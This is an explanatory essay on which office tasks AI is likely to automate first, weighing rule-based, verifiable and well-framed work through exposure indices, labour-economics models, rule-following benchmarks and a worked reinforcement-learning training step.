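# Which tasks AI automates first: verifiability, defined frames and rule-based work

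## What it means to automate a task, and three properties that may decide the order

Automation is the transfer of work from people to machines. In an office, it usually happens one task at a time. A task is automated when a machine produces a result that a person used to produce, such as a list of bank entries matched to the ledger, and nobody redoes or edits it, though somebody may still check it. Software has been taking over clerical work this way for decades. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, large language models, which are AI systems that read and write text and computer code, have widened the range of candidates for automation to include drafting, legal review, financial analysis and programming.

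AI will not automate these tasks all at once, and people who study the question disagree about what decides the order. Many economists expect work that follows explicit rules to come first, while many AI researchers expect it to be work whose results a computer can score. Some practitioners think it matters most whether someone has already defined the problem and what counts as done. Others think cost and legal liability matter more than any of these. The dispute is about cognitive work done at a computer, and it is hard to follow without clear definitions of "task", "exposed" and "first".

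### Tasks and occupations

An occupation consists of many tasks, and AI rarely automates all of them at once. The usual inventory of American work is O\*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that draws on surveys of workers and occupational experts. The August 2026 edition of O\*NET's *Task Statements* has 18,838 short task descriptions, each tied to a single occupation. A task counts as "core" if it scores at least 67% on relevance and averages at least 3 out of 5 on importance; the rest are "supplemental".

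Bookkeeping shows why the distinction between task and occupation matters. O\*NET lists 28 tasks for *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, an occupation that employed about 1.6 million Americans in 2024. The tasks include reconciling records of bank transactions, processing payroll information and completing tax forms. The same clerks also answer telephones, file papers and take in cash and cheques. Software that reconciled every account perfectly would automate only one of the 28 tasks.

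Economists model automation by treating production as a set of tasks, each of which the firm gives to a worker or a machine, whichever costs less. As del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues explain in *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the field, workers and machines compete within a task, but one task cannot replace another. Extra welding, for example, does not make up for missing brakes. As AI gets better or cheaper, machines become the cheaper option for more tasks. The model does not specify which kinds of task will reach that point first, and researchers disagree about this.

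### What AI could do: the exposure labels

Researchers usually estimate the reach of AI by rating tasks for *exposure*, meaning how much of the work AI could do or speed up. The ratings that most later work builds on come from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. They had human raters and the language model GPT-4 judge whether AI could cut the time for a piece of work by at least half at equal quality, which they took to mean that the recipient would not notice or care about the AI's help. There were three main labels:

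- E0, not exposed: the model saves little or no time, or it makes the output worse.
- E1, exposed to a language model alone: a worker with ChatGPT could halve the time.
- E2, exposed with added software: the model alone would not halve the time, but a tool that somebody could build on top of it would.

About 15% of tasks were rated E1. Adding those rated E2 raised the share to between 47% and 56%, depending on whether people or GPT-4 rated them.

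Eloundou and colleagues scored each occupation by averaging the scores of its tasks. Their preferred measure gives an E1 task one point and an E2 task half a point. An occupation with ten equally weighted tasks, two of them E1, four E2 and four E0, would score (2 + 0.5 × 4) / 10, or 0.4. The score would be 0.2 with no credit for E2 tasks and 0.6 with full credit.

Giving E2 half credit is a convention, and the choice greatly affects the totals. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) used the 2023 GPT-4 ratings to recalculate how many Americans work in occupations that score above 0.5. The answer is 5.5 million if E2 earns no credit, 36.2 million at half credit and 74.1 million at full credit. The researchers also had seven newer models rate the tasks again. In 2023, "alone" meant a chat window, but in the 2026 instructions it meant an agent, an AI system that independently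 carries out many steps with tools, with access to the web and the worker's office software. Given evidence about current AI and each workplace, the newer models put only 12% to 24% of tasks in the class that needs further software, integration or vision, compared with 41.4% for GPT-4.

A task can be exposed to AI without being automated. A lawyer who uses AI to draft a letter in half the time is still drafting it. Eloundou and colleagues said that their measure does not separate helping workers from replacing them, although in their trial labelling the 50% threshold corresponded closely to whether AI could do the core of a task or nearly all of it. Other indices use the word "exposure" for different things. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) compares seven indices. One gives the probability that a machine could take over an entire job, another the overlap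 between a job's tasks and the wording of AI patents, and another the share of feasible tasks that people already give to a particular chatbot.

The approach also assumes that a list of tasks captures the job. Eloundou and colleagues were unsure of this because competent work may depend on skills that nobody writes down as tasks, and some tasks cannot start until others are finished. They wrote that their analysis would be largely invalid if the breakdown into tasks misrepresents how people work.

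### Three meanings of "first"

The first tasks that AI can do, the first that firms use it for, and the first where hiring changes as a result can be different tasks.

Authorising drug refills and passing prescription information to pharmacies illustrates the gap between capability and deployment. Eloundou and colleagues rated this task fully exposed. In a March 2026 analysis, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed that a language model could speed it up, but had never observed Claude doing it. Legal constraints, special software and the need for a person to verify the result can all keep AI from being used for a task it could do. The gap is wide even where AI use is heaviest. In computer and mathematical occupations, the 2023 ratings imply that AI could be used for 94% of tasks, while Anthropic found that Claude covered 33%. The 33% excludes other companies' models, so it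 understates deployment, but probably not by enough to close the gap.

Automating a task does not necessarily reduce hiring, since a firm that automates one of a clerk's 28 tasks may keep the clerk and fill the hours with other work. Anthropic cites a model by the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb in which employment may not respond until AI is used to some degree in every task in the job. But employers can also stop recruiting early because they expect AI to do the work soon. In the Current Population Survey, a US government survey of households, Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment in the most exposed occupations. It did find a slowdown in the hiring of people aged 22 to 25, but this was only just statistically significant.

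Some of the disagreement over which tasks AI automates first comes from people using "automate" in these different senses. The claim that AI learns verifiable work soonest is about capability, while the claim that liability keeps people in the loop is about deployment, so both could be true of the same task.

### Three properties of a task

A task is *rule-based* if someone could write explicit instructions for it in advance. Economists often call such tasks "routine", which is a little misleading, since a task can be repetitive without being rule-based. For example, a clerk who answers similar letters all day may be unable to say exactly how they do it. The instructions also have to cover the awkward cases, so a procedure that ends with "otherwise, use your judgement" is rule-based only up to that point.

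The second property, verifiability, matters because of reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. The score may come from people, another AI model, or an automatic test, such as running a program to see whether it works. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as the source of recent gains in AI capability. The method needs some kind of score, and people disagree about how good that score has to be.

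A task is *verifiable* to the extent that a developer can score attempts at it objectively, quickly and many times over. Jason Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that checking can be far easier than doing. For example, a sudoku takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink place tasks on a scale from computer code, which either compiles or does not, to the outcomes of psychotherapy, on which professionals disagree. Verifiability in this sense matters to whoever trains the model. A firm that buys the model is concerned instead with *checking effort*, the time and expertise it takes to find out whether one finished piece of work is right. The developer may have thousands of old cases with known answers, while the firm has to check a new case without knowing the answer.

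A task is *framed* if somebody has settled the goal, the scope, the inputs that count and the standard for being finished before the work starts. A frame fixes what the worker must deliver but can leave the method entirely open. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues draw a related distinction between simple and complex tasks, based partly on how clear the goal is and how much context the worker needs. They found that more than 70% of the experiments on AI at work used simple, well-defined tasks. Most of what those experiments show about AI therefore comes from tasks that the experimenter had already framed.

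In a lot of clerical work the three properties occur together, which makes the rival views hard to tell apart. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink scored occupations from 0 to 100 on how feasible it would be to train AI on their tasks by reinforcement learning. Data entry keyers scored highest at 76, followed by payroll clerks at 75 and tax preparers at 71. These occupations have checkable outputs, but they also involve many rules, and most of the work comes with its frame already defined. If AI takes over data entry early, that would be consistent with all the rival views.

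### Six tasks that separate the properties

The useful cases are tasks that rate high on one property and low on another. The ratings below are judgements about how each task usually arises in a firm, not measurements.

| Task | Rule-based | Verifiable | Framed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconciling a bank account | High | High | High |
| Preparing a corporate tax return | High, except for contested positions | Medium: sums at once, positions only on audit | High |
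| Reviewing a nondisclosure agreement against a firm's playbook | Medium | Low to medium: lawyers may disagree | High |
| Deciding a refund under a written policy | High | Medium to high | High |
| Running a trading book for profit | Low | High over years, noisy over days | Low |
| Deciding whether to settle a lawsuit | Low | Low | Low |

The trading book has an indisputable score, in money, every day, but one day's score is weak evidence of skill. Suppose a trader's average yearly profit equals one standard deviation of the yearly swings. If the swings follow a bell curve, this trader makes money in about 84% of years but on only about 52 or 53% of days. There is also no rulebook for making the profit, and the frame is loose, because the goal of making money doesn't specify which information counts or when the job is finished. A firm can tighten the frame by fixing the instruments and the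 risk limits. Carrying out one given order at a good price is a much better-framed task than running the book.

Reviewing the nondisclosure agreement is close to the reverse. The reviewer checks the agreement, a contract to keep information secret, against a playbook, the firm's written list of clauses it prefers, will accept or must refuse. The reviewer knows which document to check, what standard to apply and when the task is finished. But the other side's lawyers can word a clause in endless ways, and two competent reviewers may disagree about whether the playbook allows an unusual wording. Only a later dispute could settle the question, and there will probably never be one.

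Only parts of the tax return are easy to verify. Software can check the arithmetic and the completeness of the forms in seconds. It is harder to check whether a bill for work on a factory roof counts as a repair or an improvement, which changes when the company may deduct it. The company may learn the answer only if the tax authority examines the return. Tax preparers can still have a high score because it averages eight features of the work, only one of which is verification, and applies to the occupation rather than to a corporate return.

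Similarly, a supervisor can easily check whether a refund decision followed the policy, but not whether the customer told the truth about the broken kettle. Settling the lawsuit is hard to check because once the parties have signed, nobody finds out what the court would have awarded. The decision may be a simple yes or no, but someone has to work out whether the client wants money, speed, silence or a precedent.

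All these ratings depend on the setting. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink told their AI raters to treat drafting correspondence as routine for a legal secretary and as high-stakes strategy for a chief executive. A refund would no longer rate high on rules and frame in a shop with no written policy.

Rules, scores and frames all suggest that the bank reconciliation will be automated early and the lawsuit late, so those two tasks are little help in choosing between the three properties. The order of the other four depends on which property matters most. Someone who looks for explicit rules expects the refund and the tax return to be automated well before the agreement, and the trading book to come late. Someone who looks for a score expects the trading book earlier, perhaps before the agreement. Someone who looks for a defined frame expects the agreement early and the trading book later again.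 This last view draws on Every's *After Automation* (2026), an essay from a company of almost 30 people that uses AI across its own coding, writing and customer service. A firm that worries most about the consequences of a mistake may keep a person on the tax return long after it has handed small refunds to AI.

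## The view that rule-based work goes first

The standard argument that rule-based work will be automated first is older than language models. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) wanted to explain why industries that adopted computers also employed more graduates. They argued that because a computer carries out stored instructions quickly and accurately, it can replace workers in "routine", or rule-based, tasks. Their office examples were record-keeping, calculation and repetitive customer service, such as a bank teller's.

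They expected computers to complement people in the rest of office work, including legal writing, medical diagnosis, selling and managing staff. Computers would make this work more valuable, but people would still do it. A lawyer who can search case law quickly does better research, but still has to write the brief.

Their model of production fits in one equation:

Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β

Q is output, R is routine work done by people, C is computing, and N is nonroutine work. β, which is between 0 and 1, sets the weight of nonroutine work in output. Because the model adds R and C, a unit of computing can replace a unit of routine labour, and no firm will pay a person more for routine work than it costs to do the same work by computer. N multiplies that sum, so cheaper routine work makes nonroutine work more valuable. If β is one half, a 1% fall in the price of computing lowers the routine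 wage by 1% and raises the nonroutine wage by about 1%. Some workers then move to nonroutine work, and computers supply all the extra routine input.

If rule-based work is automated first, the industries with the most routine work should have bought the most computers. Autor and colleagues checked this in 140 US industries. The share of workers using a computer in 1997 was about 13 percentage points higher in industries where the routine share of work had been ten points higher in 1960. But the routine share explained only about a tenth of the differences in computer use between industries.

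They also tracked the mix of tasks across the whole workforce, on a scale where the 1960 average is 50. Between 1970 and 1998, routine cognitive work fell by 8.7 points, while analytical work rose by 6.8 and work involving managing and communicating rose by 11.5. Routine cognitive work had been growing in the 1960s, before most firms had computers, and the later shifts were largest in the industries that computerised fastest. The pattern held for men and women and at every level of education, so more schooling cannot be the main cause.

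### Polanyi's paradox

The argument that tasks without explicit rules are safe from automation draws on the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". A good driver cannot write down everything that driving involves, and a person who recognises a friend's face cannot say how. Autor (2014), in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, named the problem and applied it to software. A programmer has to understand every step of a task before a computer can do it. This is possible for bookkeeping and much clerical work, but not for tasks that need flexibility, judgement or common sense, because people do those using tacit knowledge, which they cannot fully put into words.

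Whether a task is rule-based has little to do with how hard people find it. Autor's examples of work that computers did badly were developing a hypothesis and organising a closet. In 2003, Autor and colleagues classed reading the scrawled handwriting on a cheque as nonroutine, although most adults can do it easily.

Firms could sometimes avoid the problem by changing the task. A cash machine of that period could not compare signatures, as a bank teller did, but it still took over much of the teller's work. The other approach was to build machines that learn from examples, and so pick up rules that people follow but cannot state. Autor described that research in 2014 but still thought the obstacles were immense.

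### What happened to two kinds of clerk

The history of accounting clerks and inventory clerks supports the view about tasks, but it also shows how little the view says about jobs. Both occupations were full of routine work in 1980. Accounting clerks recorded transactions and reconciled bank statements, while inventory clerks kept stock records and computed prices. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, compared what happened to them by 2018, with wages adjusted for inflation:

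| Occupation | Jobs, 1980 | Jobs, 2018 | Hourly wage, 1980 | Hourly wage, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Accounting clerks' wages rose by 39% while their employment fell by 32%. Inventory clerks' wages fell by 13% and their employment rose by 175%. (The job counts come from census data and do not form one series with the figure of about 1.6 million bookkeeping clerks for 2024.)

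Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to the tasks that were left. Software took over the easier parts of the accounting clerks' job, filing and basic arithmetic. The remaining work was mostly solving problems in the accounts, so fewer people qualified for it and those who did could earn more. For inventory clerks, stock systems and handheld scanners took over tracking and pricing, which had needed the most training. That left counting and stocking, which many more people could do, and the larger supply of workers held wages down.

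This explanation is probably incomplete. Autor and Thompson concede that employment of accounting clerks may have fallen because more productive clerks could meet all the demand for bookkeeping. Online shopping also created warehouse jobs, regardless of how the skills they required changed. But the pattern extends beyond these two occupations. Autor and Thompson compared task lists from 1977 and 2018 across 303 occupations, treating rare, specialised words in a task's description as a sign of expertise. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, an essay on the same research, they report that wages rose by 18% where the expertise a job required rose by one standard deviation. Employment tended to move in the opposite direction.

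Even if machines take over the tasks that follow rules, the people who did those tasks could end up better or worse off.

In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne rated 702 US occupations on how easily computers could take them over, and put 47% of US employment at high risk. Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn later looked at the tasks within each occupation and put the share at high risk at between 9% and 14% across OECD countries, as Gupta and Kumar (2026) recount in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*. Much of the gap comes from jobs in which computers could do some tasks but not others. Both estimates predate large language models and are now more useful as history than as forecasts.

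### Approving an invoice

The modern form of the rule-based view holds that a lot of office work follows simple rules and stayed with people only because the inputs were letters, scans and emails. Programmers could often have written the rules as code long ago. In 1986, Sergot, Sadri, Kowalski and colleagues turned the British Nationality Act into a working logic program, as Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) recall in *Confidently Wrong*. Such a program can work out whether someone qualifies as a citizen, but only after somebody reads the birth certificate and types in the facts. Language models can now do much of that reading.

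Suppose a firm has this rule for paying suppliers:

```
approve the invoice if
    the supplier and order number match an open order, and
    the firm has not already paid this invoice, and
    the quantity billed is no more than the quantity received, and
    the unit price is no more than the price ordered, and
    the total is under $5,000
otherwise send it to a person
```

Suppose a firm has ordered 40 chairs at $62 each. The supplier sends an electronic invoice with the order number, the quantity, the price and a total of $2,480, and the warehouse has logged 40 chairs. A short program checks the invoice against the order and the warehouse record, then approves the payment. Firms have been able to do this without AI for decades.

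Suppose the supplier emails a scanned bill instead. The scan shows 40 chairs and $2,480, but no order number. In the email, the supplier says that two chairs are delayed and asks the firm to pay for 38 for now. The program cannot use any of this because it needs each fact in a fixed field. A clerk used to read the email, look up the order and type in the details.

A language model can take over the clerk's part. It finds the supplier's only open order for chairs and fills in the fields: the order number, 38 chairs, $62 each, $2,356 in total. The program then runs the same five checks, finds that the warehouse has logged 38 chairs, and approves $2,356.

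The code catches some of the model's mistakes. If the model had copied the quantity of 40 from the scan, the comparison with the warehouse record would have failed and the invoice would have gone to a person. But the code misses mistakes that satisfy the rule. If the email had also offered a 5% discount for the delay and the model had missed it, all five checks would still have passed and the firm would have overpaid by $117.80.

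The model also relied on the email over the bill, a choice the rule does not cover. The firm could add a line about which document counts, but suppliers will keep sending documents that are unclear in new ways. Some of the judgement now happens in the reading step, even though the rule is as explicit as before.

### How well language models apply written rules

Having ordinary code apply the rule, as in the invoice example, is safer than asking a language model to do everything. *RuleArena* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 816 problems governed by 95 real rules. The models had to work out airline baggage fees, calculate income tax and decide whether deals between National Basketball Association (NBA) teams broke the league's rules. Each model received the rules in its instructions, which could run to 20,000 tokens (word fragments). Even with a worked example, OpenAI's o1-preview,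 a leading model at the time, solved 63% of the easiest baggage problems and 46% of the hardest, which simply had more bags.

Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026), in *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, used the same problems to test the division of labour in the invoice example. A language model first translated each policy into formal logic, once. For each case after that, a second model only extracted the facts, and a solver, a conventional program that works out what follows from a set of logical statements, applied the rules. They added a fourth set of cases, in which the model had to judge whether a situation at work broke a human resources (HR) policy. These are the shares of correct answers with GPT-OSS-120B, a model that OpenAI lets anyone download:

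| Rules | Model alone | Model extracts facts, solver applies rules |
|---|---|---|
| Airline baggage fees | 38% | 100% |
| Income tax | 7% | 31% |
| NBA deals | 25% | 48% |
| HR policy | 95% | 96% |

The split approach also did better when the researchers reworded the questions. On the reworded tax problems, the model alone got none right, while the split approach got 29%. On baggage fees, the split approach used about a tenth as many tokens, which makes it cheaper to run.

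The split sometimes fell short for reasons other than poor reading. All four models that Nair and colleagues tried scored exactly 31% on tax with the solver, which suggests that the translated tax code limited them, rather than how well they read each case. The logical version of the baggage policy didn't specify which bag travelled free, so it allowed more than one total in 94 of the 300 cases, and the researchers had to add an instruction to pick the cheapest. The solver barely helped with the HR policy, because the rules were short and the hard part was deciding whether someone's behaviour broke them. That decision can require judgement even when the rule is explicit.

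Newer models are much better at long rules, but they still make many mistakes when the facts are scattered. In October 2026, *RuleTrek* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues) tested 11 models, none of them from Anthropic, on 240 cases in areas from tax to procurement and database administration. Each model worked as an agent in a folder of files and had 30 minutes per case to find the relevant rules in the original documents, gather the facts from spreadsheets, forms and logs, and produce an answer. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol scored highest, with 55 out of 100. Wrong answers scored zero and right ones earned points for the quality of their reasoning, so its share of right answers was probably somewhat higher than 55%.

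The models' average score fell from 76.5 on cases with at most three rules to 23.6 on cases with at least 14. But the number of rules can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-6.1-Sol scored 86 on tax, where cases averaged 12 rules, and only 27 on procurement, where they averaged nine. In just over half of its failures, the first decisive mistake was choosing the wrong set of rules even though it had the relevant evidence. When Yuan and colleagues supplied the correct rules, the score rose only to 60, so putting the facts together and applying the rules must also be hard.

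Exceptions to exceptions also cause errors. Simpson and colleagues, whose company sells a rules engine and so has an interest in the result, tested requirements with an exception that another condition can override. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 cases right under an invented law on certifying spacecraft, and the other seven were wrongful refusals. They ran those seven cases ten more times each, and the model got all 70 attempts wrong. A more explicit prompt cut the wrongful refusals from seven to four but produced 20 wrongful approvals.

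By April most of the original errors had disappeared, though the model's name had not changed. The model had improved, but such changes make it harder for a firm to show a regulator that it applies a rule the same way every time. Ordinary code avoids this problem because it gives the same answer until somebody edits it.

### Two problems for the view

The modern form of the view explains why AI can automate the email version of the invoice. But rule-following has two weaknesses as a general guide to what AI automates first.

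Ordinary software had already taken over much of the work that was easy to code. Zhou and colleagues wrote scripts to calculate the right answers to their baggage and tax problems, so they did not need people to work them out. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) likewise supplies a logic program for every case in a set covering tax, baggage, housing and immigration rules. If a task has clean inputs and explicit rules, a firm could have automated it without a language model.

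The rule-based work that people still do is therefore unusual. Some of it has messy inputs, and some has rules that apply to too few cases to justify a programmer's time. Language models help with both, since they can read messy inputs and translate a written policy into code, as Nair and colleagues had one do. This work is becoming automatable now because reading and programming take less effort than before. Its rules don't explain the timing, since they already existed.

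The more serious weakness is that language models do well at work that nobody can reduce to rules, including some that Autor and colleagues expected to stay with people, such as legal writing. Autor and Thompson now think that AI has "arguably overcome" Polanyi's paradox. An older diagnostic program that used ten variables could not discover that an eleventh mattered, because it only adjusted the parameters its programmers had given it. A modern system can find the eleventh in the data, but it usually cannot explain what it has learned. The machine therefore has tacit knowledge that people lack, which Autor calls "Polanyi's revenge".

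Eloundou and colleagues' exposure ratings were highest for well-paid occupations that require a degree. Gupta and Kumar say this result upends the idea that technology mainly threatens routine work. AI models also do well on business analysis, which seldom has a set procedure. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the 615 questions in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), a benchmark based on business cases.

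A defender of the rule-based view could fairly reply that helping with analysis is different from automating it. Under a stricter score for complete answers, Claude Fable 5 got only 51% on the same questions, so a person would often have to fill in what is missing. But the same distinction applies to rule-based work, as the procurement cases show, and the stricter score has risen quickly from 13% for GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model. These results don't suggest that models must master written rules before they can do analysis.

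### Where the six tasks fall

The rule-based view puts the bank reconciliation first. Ordinary software can already match entries that share a reference number and an amount, so AI would handle the rest, such as a payment with a misspelt name. The refund comes next. Its policy is short, and language models can extract the facts from messages like the customer's, although an agent that deals with customers directly also has to keep to the policy when they argue. The corporate tax return follows, apart from its contested positions. It has far more rules than the refund, but software can apply most of them once somebody has sorted out the records.

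On this view, the nondisclosure agreement comes later, and the trading book and the lawsuit come last. Placing the trading book last is the hardest to defend, because it assumes that a machine needs written instructions. That was true of the software that Autor and colleagues studied, but not of a model that learns from results. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, says that older software automates what people can specify, while AI automates what they can verify. A trading book's results can be verified, since it produces a profit or a loss every day.

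## The view that verifiable work goes first

In his November 2025 blog post *Verifiability*, Karpathy accepts that the rule-based view was right for the 1980s, when programmers wrote all software by hand. Developers can now also produce programs that nobody could write by hand. They choose an objective, such as the share of cases a program gets right, and training searches for a neural network that does well on it. Karpathy therefore thinks forecasters should now ask how far an AI can practise a task.

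To practise a task, an AI needs it to be "resettable" (it can start a fresh attempt), "efficient" (it can make a great many attempts) and "rewardable" (an automatic process can score each attempt). Karpathy expects fast progress on tasks that meet all three requirements, possibly beyond the best human experts. Progress is slower on other tasks, where a model has to rely on imitating people or on skills carrying over from elsewhere. This would explain why AI can be brilliant at hard mathematics but mediocre at work that depends on context and common sense.

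A score is not enough for the trading book, because nobody can reset the market. A developer can replay last year's prices thousands of times, but those prices will not react to the model's orders as real ones would. A bank reconciliation, by contrast, meets all three conditions. The developer can take a month that an accountant has already reconciled, have the model reconcile it as many times as necessary, and compare each attempt with the accountant's answer.

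### Verifier's law

Wei, an AI researcher, had made a similar argument in July 2025 under the name "verifier's law". It holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. Wei lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

- Objective truth: everyone agrees which solutions are good.
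- Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- Scale: a developer can check many solutions at once.
- Low noise: the score closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- Continuous reward: it is easy to rank solutions from better to worse, as well as to separate right from wrong.

People can make a task more verifiable by doing some work in advance. Reading a program for mistakes is tedious, but once somebody has written a thorough set of tests, a computer can check any number of attempts. An answer key does the same for a mathematics problem, and a firm's finished cases can also be used this way. A task's verifiability can therefore change, because it depends partly on how much of this work people have already done.

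Wei's main evidence for the law is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But Wei also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. If so, the popular benchmarks contain few hard-to-verify tasks, and their history is not evidence that AI learns such tasks more slowly.

The economist Daron Acemoglu made a related distinction between "easy" and "hard" tasks in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). An easy task has a reliable, observable measure of success and a simple link between what the worker does and how well it turns out. A hard task, such as finding the cause of a persistent cough, depends on many details of the situation and often has no objective measure of success to learn from. Because verifiability is only half of this distinction, Acemoglu would still class a task with a perfect measure of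 success as hard if how to succeed were complicated, whereas Wei would expect AI to master it.

The verifiability view puts the bank reconciliation first among the six office tasks. The refund is second because its written policy is close to an answer key, and the checkable parts of the tax return come next. Lawyers disagree about the nondisclosure agreement and the trading book's results are noisy, so either could come fourth. The lawsuit is last. The rule-based view gives almost the same order. Programming and mathematics are better for testing the two views against each other, because the work is easy to check but nobody can write down the steps in advance.

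### One training step

Suppose a developer is training a language model to reconcile bank accounts. One training case is a bank statement and a ledger that an accountant has already matched. The model attempts the case 16 times, and a program scores each attempt 1 if every match agrees with the accountant's and 0 otherwise. Four of the attempts score 1.

The average score is 4/16, or 0.25. The training method subtracts this average from each score:

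- Each passing attempt gets 1 − 0.25 = +0.75.
- Each failing attempt gets 0 − 0.25 = −0.25.

Training then changes the model's parameters slightly, making the model more likely to produce the text of the four passing attempts and less likely to produce the text of the 12 failures. Each pass has three times the weight of each failure because passes are rarer. The developer repeats this over thousands of cases. No one ever explains to the model how to match entries or why an attempt was wrong.

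This is a simplified form of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Bay and Yearick (2026) call GRPO the workhorse of this kind of training in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which is 0.43 here, so the two values become +1.73 and −0.58. This division gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model, which *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) criticised as a bias. The simplified form avoids this by leaving out the division.

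If all 16 attempts pass or all 16 fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. *DAPO* (2025), a training system, therefore discards such problems and draws new ones until it has enough with mixed results.

How often this happens depends on how good the model already is. If its chance of passing is p and it makes G attempts, all of them get the same score with probability

p^G + (1 − p)^G

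A model trained on a group of 16 attempts at a task learns nothing if every attempt gets the same result. If each attempt has a 25% chance of passing, this happens about 1% of the time. If the chance of passing is 1%, it happens about 85% of the time, so most of the computing on such a task is wasted. Bay and Yearick applied the formula for this probability to 215,608 mathematics problems with known success rates and found that the model would learn nothing from 44% of groups of eight attempts.

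A model can therefore learn a task this way only if there is a reliable check and the model already succeeds now and then. It usually gets that initial ability from training on text that people wrote. The choice of training examples also matters. *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (Kargwal, 2026) reports experiments by Snorkel AI, a company that supplies training data. Training on 100 examples of mixed difficulty gave 44.2% accuracy on the test, the same as training on 500 easier ones. With 500 mixed examples and the same training budget, accuracy fell to 35.5%. Verifiability cannot explain the difference, because all of these examples were checkable.

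### Work that produces its own training data

A developer needs cases for the model to practise on, and firms create cases whenever they do the work. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, built an economic model around this loop. Each completed task adds to the stock of data about that task. The data make machines better at it, firms then use machines for more of it, and this creates more data. The productivity of a machine at task i is

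f_i × D_i^η

D_i is the stock of data about the task. η lies between 0 and 1 and sets how quickly extra data become less useful. f_i measures how well this particular task turns data into productivity.

This model has no variable for verifiability, but Farboodi and colleagues mention it as one reason f_i might be high, since a verifiable task may yield more usable data each time somebody completes it. They also suggest that f_i could be low for long procedures with rare feedback. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink cite them as arguing that verifiability and frequent feedback are the main influences on how much useful data a task generates, which is a stronger claim than they make. The model shows what would happen if verifiable tasks produced more data, but offers no evidence that they do.

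Even within the model, the advantage might be modest. Farboodi and colleagues set η to 0.2 in most of their simulations. At that value, doubling the data on a task raises machine productivity by about 15%, and ten times the data raises it by about 58%. A harder-to-check task could make up the difference if firms had kept many more records of it. Farboodi and colleagues do not explore this possibility, because they assume that the tasks with the highest f_i also start with the most data.

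The model is more useful for understanding what happens after the first tasks are automated. In one version, a core of data-rich tasks, such as coding, produces data that help mainly with other core tasks. Machines become so productive at these tasks that computing power is more valuable there than elsewhere, so a stronger feedback loop in the core can delay the automation of all other tasks. Fast progress in programming would then be a poor guide to how soon AI automates other office work.

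The last tasks could also take very long to automate. If one task can't easily replace another, machines eventually do almost everything, but with η at 0.2, the share of tasks left to people halves only when the total time elapsed has grown about sixteenfold. This result assumes a fixed amount of capital, including computing power. When Farboodi and colleagues let capital grow, full automation arrives in a finite time.

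### An index of what AI could learn

The reinforcement learning scores that Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink gave to occupations make up their RL Feasibility Index, which covers 17,951 O\*NET tasks in 894 occupations. A language model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, first judged whether each task needs a physical body. The 43.9% that do received a score of zero. The model then rated the remaining tasks from 1 to 10 on eight features:

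| Feature | What earns a high rating | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | A program can check the result with certainty | 5.2 |
| Simulation | A developer can copy the work setting cheaply in software | 5.6 |
| Information | Everything relevant is available in structured digital form | 5.8 |
| Variability | Every case has the same structure | 4.4 |
| Decision depth | The task takes one step, rather than a long chain of decisions | 5.4 |
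| Feedback | Signals about performance are immediate and specific | 5.9 |
| Tools | Software can do the work through text, code or a programming interface | 6.6 |
| Output | The task leaves a product that a grader can judge on its own | 6.6 |

The index rescales the average of the eight ratings to run from 0 to 100:

index = (average rating − 1) / 9 × 100

Suppose a bank reconciliation were rated 9, 9, 8, 7, 7, 8, 7 and 9. The average is 8, which gives an index of 78. Each occupation's score is the average over its tasks, with more weight on the important ones.

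Verification contributes only an eighth of the score. If nobody could agree on how to check the reconciliation, its verification rating would fall from 9 to 1, but the index would fall only from 78 to 67. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink defend the equal weights by arguing that a verifiable task is no use for training if a developer can't simulate it, and that a task a developer can simulate is no use if it can't be verified. But if training needs both, a high rating on one shouldn't make up for a low rating on the other, as it does in an average. The problem is smaller in practice because most of the ratings rise and fall together.

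Data entry keyers, payroll clerks and tax preparers are in the top ten. The others are proofreaders (76), order clerks (74), statistical assistants (72), travel agents (72), credit authorisers and clerks (71), insurance claims and policy clerks (70) and data warehousing specialists (70).

Most of this list also fits the rule-based view, since it is largely record-keeping, calculation and customer service. This overlap comes partly from how the index rates tasks, because a task gets the top rating for variability when all its cases have the same structure. The tasks at the top of the index are therefore not evidence for one view over the other.

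Among broad groups of occupations, computer and mathematical work has the highest average index score, at 56, ahead of office and administrative support at 53. Software development follows few explicit rules, but programmers can verify the result by testing it. By seniority, the index is highest for mid-level workers and lowest for executives, whose results are harder to judge.

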